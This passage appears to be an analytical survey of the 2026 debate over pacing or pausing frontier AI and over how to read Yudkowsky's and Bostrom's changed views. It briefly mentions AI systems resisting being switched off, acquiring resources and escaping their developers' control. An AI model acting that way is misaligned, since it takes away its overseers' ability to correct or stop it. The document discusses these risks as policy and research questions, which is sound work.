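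Häggström admired the frankness about risk in Amodei's essay but thought Amodei had dismissed the main reason for expecting disaster, the theory of instrumental convergence. It holds that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Amodei had written that a decade of working with messy AI systems had made him sceptical of such theoretical predictions. Häggström replied that if this experience gives grounds for optimism, Amodei should say what those grounds are. The ending, which closes with "We have no time to lose", appalled him most, and he thought Amodei saw himself as a kind of superhero leading humanity to a glorious future.

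This criticism applies to the replacement argument because a developer that underestimates the danger of its own system will overestimate the good it does by winning. Rival companies may each believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right.

By September, Amodei had changed his advice. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for a slowdown, though it still warns that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He wants outside evaluators first, then an agreement on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the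 risk.

In a second part, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods fits the race table, because a developer may prefer a long wait for everyone and still refuse to wait that long alone.

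*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slow down to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, waiting 14 days for each would postpone it by 84 days. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever competitors do.

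### Should a careful company stop alone?

The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with Häggström. In autumn 2026, he criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to build up a lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. He thinks a company that stops alone gives up this chance. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander puts the chance that a very good version of this plan would work at over 90 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it extremely wild to expect a solution within a lead of six to twelve months.

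Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that both sides can use the same reasoning. A company that thinks "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" gives its rival a reason to think the same. He argues that the careful version of this plan leads to much the same behaviour as crude nationalism, and he prefers methods that would still be good if everyone adopted them.

Alexander replied that failing to reach an agreement doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead imagines a company that works on safety, learns that another company is building a doomsday device, and starts building one too on the grounds that its own staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee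 should stay or condemn both companies.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because a missile can deter an enemy without being launched, while a superintelligence that escapes its developer's control may kill the developer too. But Alexander is right that stopping unilaterally could make matters worse if it handed the lead to someone much more reckless.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option between racing and stopping for good, in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. A company three months ahead could try this for two months and still be ahead. Irving admits that the evidence about whether rivals had really followed would be ambiguous, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

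A company would give up even less by promising to stop if everyone else does. Protesters asked the companies to make this promise in March 2026. At that time, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like it in principle, and Anthropic had shown interest without committing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026).

Companies can also make conditional promises that allow weaker safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). But in 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. This pause and Anthropic's delay suggest that a company can slow down somewhat on its own,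 at least for weeks.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. In his statement, which appears in translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he blamed the replacement argument. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. In his view, speeding up for this reason requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

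Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, though he considered current models low-risk. His former colleague Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026) two weeks after leaving. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He went to METR to help show that outsiders can check what companies are doing.

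On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026). He accepts that staff at these companies have information and resources that the public lacks. But he rejects the claims that America must beat China in the AI race, or that one company must beat another, because none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He also says that safety work inside the companies isn't doing enough to slow the race.

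Whether someone should leave depends partly on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable slows the company slightly by leaving, even if it soon finds a replacement. A safety researcher who leaves may leave behind a team that worries less about risk. But one who stays might make a dangerous model look acceptable, and outside work such as Benton's may do more good. A public resignation can also have a larger effect than the loss of one worker. Attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, but several chief executives called for a slowdown in the same days, so the surge wasn't all due to him.

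The replacement argument is also much stronger when applied to one employee than to a thousand. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people across every American frontier company signed a letter in 2026 asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. A company can replace one of them in a month or two, but if most of them refused to continue without an agreement, no company could replace them quickly.

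Employees have reason to examine their own answers closely. Anthropic's share offering in November made many of its staff millionaires, and someone in that position will want to believe that staying is also best for humanity. Bengio admits that he once ignored the dangers because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he urges researchers to look honestly at their work and its consequences.

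### How a pause could backfire

An agreement to pause would stop others from building the technology only if it were well designed. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for reasons involving bad timing, displacement, accumulated computing power, enforcement and prohibitions that never end.

A pause may come too early, using up people's patience while researchers have only weak systems to study, or too late, when a dangerous system is already running. Supporters can answer the first worry by pointing to how much researchers now learn from existing models. To address the second, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent, suggests that America and China build the means for a pause now and agree on a "red line" that would trigger it.

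Displacement means that work moves from careful developers to careless ones, or to countries outside the agreement. The supporter in the dialogue replies that the proposal is for a mutual pause with monitoring on both sides, and has to repeat this because the opponent keeps mistaking it for a unilateral one. The supporter adds that China has more to gain than America from stopping the race because it is behind. That is plausible, but a country that is behind also has more to gain from cheating.

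Factories would go on making chips during a pause. If developers' computing power doubled every year, they would have eight times as much after three years, and could jump to a far stronger system without learning from the ones in between. Gan found that faster progress after a pause could help, but assumed that such jumps add no danger. An agreement could raise the limit on computing power in steps instead of lifting it all at once. Amodei's waiting period would also help, since it would apply after every major advance.

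Enforcement could also be dangerous. A strict regime might drive research into secrecy, as Yudkowsky once warned, or lead to war with a country that refused to comply. It would also give officials great power. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Supporters reply that inspectors could monitor data centres less intrusively than they have monitored nuclear facilities, and that people could keep using existing models. This reply would be less convincing if developers learned to do dangerous training with far fewer chips, without large, visible data centres.

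Finally, a temporary halt might become permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. The supporter in the dialogue would have both governments agree on "green lines", the methods of control they would need to see before development resumed. The governments could also make the pause expire unless they renewed it.

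Some of these safeguards conflict. An expiry date protects people from an endless ban, but it also lets every developer plan to have its chips ready when the ban ends. Stricter inspection makes displacement less likely but gives inspectors more power. Governments that wait until a crisis to design a pause will have to make these choices in a hurry.

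## How should sources be read when their authors have changed their minds?

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to evade any regulation of AI research, but by 2025 he wanted a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should put safety before speed, but a paper he published in 2026 used the slogan "swift to harbor". An undated quotation from either man could therefore be used to support almost either side of the debate.

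### Yudkowsky from 1996 to 2025

Yudkowsky's position changed in stages. The last column shows whether the evidence comes from the time or from memory.

| Date | What he wanted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The singularity as fast as possible, to find the meaning of life | Essay announcement and e-mail of the time |
| 1998–1999 | The same speed, now also to get AI before humanity destroyed itself | E-mails and an essay of the time |
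| 2000–2001 | Speed, and a design that would make the AI benevolent | *The Singularitarian Principles* and *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Late 2002 | To stop until he knew how to build it safely | His recollections of 2008 |
| 2025 | A worldwide ban | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

The first two rows recommend the same action for different reasons. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls noticing in 1997 or 1998 that humanity could die out, and keeping his plan with a new justification. The documents support his account. In 1998 he told Bostrom that delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, also quotes an essay, last revised in about 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. An objection to the first reason, such as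 that a superintelligence might not care about the meaning of life, does not affect the second, so even a citation to "Yudkowsky's early case for speed" needs a year to show which reason is meant.

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's interest in what he called Friendly AI began as a minor fix to his earlier theory. In 2000 he still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. He could easily dismiss this on his premises, since if nothing is right, respecting what people want isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them, and the conflict could prevent the right outcome if life did have a meaning. He also didn't want to mislead Brian Atkins, who was funding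 the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather stay alive.

He therefore tried to work out a fallback morality for an AI that found no meaning in life. This made him think in detail, for the first time, about how to put a morality into a machine, and he says this work did more to change his mind than his reasons for starting it did.

*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the next step. While planning a science-fiction story, Yudkowsky imagined a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and came to see all three as processes that restrict the future to a narrow range of possibilities, which need not be good. A powerful enough machine would pursue whatever goal its builders had given it. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything in reach into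 general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 and recalls knowing that he had to stop, meaning he had to admit that he wasn't ready to write code. He found this hard because other researchers respected people who had a program or were about to start one. He hadn't given up the idea of building a superintelligence himself. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment page, written by 2005, in which he still thought a few brilliant programmers might be enough.

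The rule he drew from the episode was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In 2008 he presented it as what he should have told himself, and he did not call in the essay for governments to stop anyone else. By 2025 he wanted to hold everyone to a similar standard. He and Soares propose banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, according to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Someone could accept the rule for a single developer and still reject the ban, for instance because enforcing it might lead to war.

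### How far to trust the recollections

The 2008 essays are the best account of why Yudkowsky changed his mind, but he wrote them about six years later, to teach lessons about reasoning. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he warns that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the year, that he can hardly bear to read his old work, and that people who were present have already corrected him once. One commenter, who remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier.

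Documents from the time narrow the range of possible dates. When Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles* in April 2001, he still thought the fastest possible singularity was humanity's best chance, so he must have stopped after that. On 9 December 2002, in a message that another commenter found, he wrote that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence. But he thought this would take at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. The commenter couldn't tell whether he wrote this before or after he changed his mind. The message is compatible with his having stopped writing code, but he evidently still felt that time was short.

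The order of events in 1996 is also less clear than the essays suggest. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky says he first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion that year and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. He places his "real wrong turn" later, when someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral and he decided that great intelligence must bring great morality. But he had already called superintelligences ethical in a December 1996 e-mail, so the wrong turn, if it came later, came that same year.

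Yudkowsky sometimes judges his younger self more harshly than the documents support. He portrays himself between 1997 and 2000 as sure that any superintelligence would do what was right. But in September 1998 he already doubted that this would stop it from taking people apart, and by April 2001 he called its goodness only "probably true". People who describe how they changed their minds have a reason to make their old view seem simpler and more certain than it was. His texts from the 1990s are therefore better evidence of what he believed then than his 2008 essays, which are more useful for learning what he later thought was wrong with those beliefs.

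### The notice that everything before 2003 is obsolete

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". On the same page, he makes a partial exception for a 2002 book chapter, whose theory he no longer thinks is useful for building AI but calls a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. Elsewhere, he has put the cutoff at 2001 and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call".

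Since the notice is so plain, nobody should present the slogan of 1996 or the manifesto of 2001 as Yudkowsky's current opinion. They remain good evidence of what enthusiasts for the singularity once believed, and some people still find the reasoning attractive. One LessWrong reader wrote that the old argument about the meaning of life looked very logical, but also saw the singularity as an extreme threat to humanity. Another was glad to find someone who shared the ideas of the "Old Eliezer", and thought Yudkowsky had become irrational and let his emotions take over.

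The same thread includes advice to "check the date" if something by Yudkowsky still sounds absurd after other checks, because anything from before about 2003 is "me as a kid". The phrase "me as a kid" shows that the advice is Yudkowsky's own.

We can learn from a date that he no longer holds the view, but not that the view is wrong. The first reader has a point, because the argument's conclusion more or less follows from its premises. He defended those premises in 1997 and has since given them up, but that doesn't change whether they are true.

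The second reader's explanation leaves out the reasons the author gave. He gave one of them on the same page as the notice, in reply to his own 1998 claim that an AI rebuilding its mind would lose any unjustified goals. He compared such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

A notice that authors no longer endorse a paper is much weaker evidence against it when they don't explain why. They may have disowned it because it was wrong, because it embarrasses them or because they have moved on to something else, and a reader can't tell which.

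Even a well-explained retraction supports only what its reasons support. If a powerful machine can have any goal, nobody can count on a superintelligence being good. It doesn't follow that nearly any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, which is the much stronger claim behind the proposed ban. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that claim with further arguments, which have to be judged separately, because correcting one mistake doesn't keep a person from making another.

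### Did Bostrom change his mind?

Bostrom has not published a retraction, but Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk We Have to Take* (2026) describes him as a philosopher who once seemed to be growing pessimistic about AI and now seems to be changing direction. His own texts suggest that his conclusions have changed far less than the question he is addressing.

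Nick Bostrom's case for caution in the 1998 e-mails appealed to the interests of existing people, as did his later case for limited delay. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) advises putting safety first, but it also remarks that those who count only existing people should put more emphasis on speed. The advice became famous, and Bostrom worked out the remark in detail in 2026.

He had also made the same point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that people who count only the living have more reason to rush, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century. He ends the book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Readers who remember the priority but forget the qualification will see the 2026 paper as a reversal.

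Bostrom explained the difference in the LessWrong discussion of the 2026 paper, pointing out that his papers of 2001, 2003 and 2013 had mostly taken the impersonal view. He asked whether his critics would condemn those too, since governments are even further from acting on that view. In a *Wired* interview that Futurism quotes, the journalist Steven Levy objected that nobody else would be born after extinction. Bostrom replied that he had been very concerned with that, but was "looking at a different question" in this paper.

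The change of standpoint alone could explain the difference, even if his beliefs about AI stayed the same. In the example where the best wait for people now alive was 9.4 years, the best wait for humanity's survival was about 38 years, with the same danger from AI and the same progress in safety work. For 9.4 years to be the best wait for humanity's survival too, the background risk of extinction would have to be about 2.4 per cent a year instead of 0.1.

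Some of Bostrom's beliefs have changed too, though the clearest change came earlier and made him more cautious. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, he concluded that the total risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from nanotechnology and other dangers. By 2014 he thought that, unless the other dangers were very high, bringing superintelligence forward was probably bad from the impersonal standpoint because it would leave less time to work out how to control it. Anyone who cites "Bostrom 2003" for the view that safety requires delay therefore has to specify which paper they mean.

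Since 2014, Bostrom seems to have become more worried that people might never build superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that Bostrom spent the first 80 per cent of an interview with the website UnHerd on existential risk. He then said it was unlikely but possible that excessive fear of AI would prevent people from ever building it, which he thought would be a tragedy. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the interview with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." But this worry fits Bostrom's older view well, because never building superintelligence could itself be an existential catastrophe.

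His belief in a "safety windfall" might be a more important change. If researchers learn fastest once they have a nearly finished system, extra years before that point are worth less than he implied in 2014. That would weaken the case for delay on the impersonal view too. It wouldn't reverse the case by itself, since even slow progress on safety can justify decades of delay to someone who counts future generations, and he hasn't published the calculation.

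Nothing suggests that Bostrom now thinks AI is safe. Häggström, although dismayed by the 2026 paper, notes that Bostrom doesn't retract his earlier view that extinction is a substantial risk. The paper's tables cover starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, so readers can't infer his own estimate from them.

Bostrom's moral views are harder to determine. One LessWrong critic was fairly confident that he wants the interests of living people to play a major role in policy, and offered to bet on it. Bostrom says only that such a view could be part of a more plausible one. He hasn't said how much weight he gives it, but if he gives it more than he did in 2003, his moral standpoint has partly changed.

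A fair citation of the 2026 paper therefore has to include its standpoint as well as its date. It is accurate to write that "Bostrom (2026) finds that moving quickly is often best for people now alive", but misleading to write only that "Bostrom argues for moving quickly". The citation should also include the version, because he labels the paper version 1.0 of a working paper and gives a link for later revisions.

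### Do early errors count against later forecasts?

In 2008 a reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked Yudkowsky how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. The reader added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took up the question in June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity".

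Garfinkel thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his estimate of the risk no more weight than that of anyone else who was intelligent and had thought about the subject for a long time. He took his examples from several stages of Yudkowsky's career:

- In about 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as the likely result.
- In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
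- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having some deep insights and building a self-improving AI in a basement, with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. AI does now speed up AI research, as he expected, but it does so in the data centres of large companies.
- By the early 2010s, he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, although Garfinkel thought the arguments still had large gaps.

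Garfinkel doesn't think the notice about obsolete work settles the matter. When Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to see that an AI might not be good, rather than why he was so confident about dates and technologies. In his advice to check the date, Yudkowsky does mention that he was once young enough to "proclaim AI timelines", but he treats this as something he grew out of, whereas Garfinkel suspects a lasting habit. The debate with Hanson supports Garfinkel, because it took place years after the cut-off.

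Some readers compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a foolish school essay, which nobody should hold against an adult. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the danger. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the new one. This is a good reply, and the forecast is relevant to Yudkowsky's views on how soon a technology will destroy us, though it would be unfair to hold it against his views on ethics.

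Everyone could see that Yudkowsky's prediction that people would have nanotechnology by 2010 failed. His defenders also cannot discount that failure by arguing that a correct prediction of extinction would have left nobody to confirm it. That argument applies to the separate prediction that nanotechnology would kill people once they had it.

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked out Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full record would look better. Such selection can greatly change how much we should trust the next prediction. If a good forecaster's dramatic predictions come true half the time and an alarmist's a tenth of the time, and we start out thinking that a person is equally likely to be either, we should give the next dramatic prediction a 30 per cent chance. After two failures, we should lower that to 19 per cent. But if the list had left out two successes, the right figure would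 be 45 per cent. The examples therefore show that Yudkowsky can be badly overconfident, but not how often.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that a mixed record comes with having original ideas, and that people with cleaner records have often made no bold claims. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his general outlook very seriously, because it had helped to identify the problem. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. For example, he said, the first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true.

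Garfinkel later revised his position in reflections he added after the discussion. He accepted that he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, and said he should either have argued for it properly or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He still held that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions. Anyone who cites the post should therefore cite the reflections too.

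Ngo also thought that halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change a practical decision, such as which research to fund. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. If catastrophe from AI is 99.99 per cent likely, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, whereas at 50 per cent it does in half.

Shah is closer to the truth on the timing of superintelligence. If the risk is 90 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.08 percentage points. If the risk is 45 per cent, the delay has to lower it by about 0.4 points, more than five times as much. Readers who rely on Yudkowsky's number therefore need to know how far to trust his judgment, but they can instead work through his arguments and test each premise, whatever he predicted in 1999.
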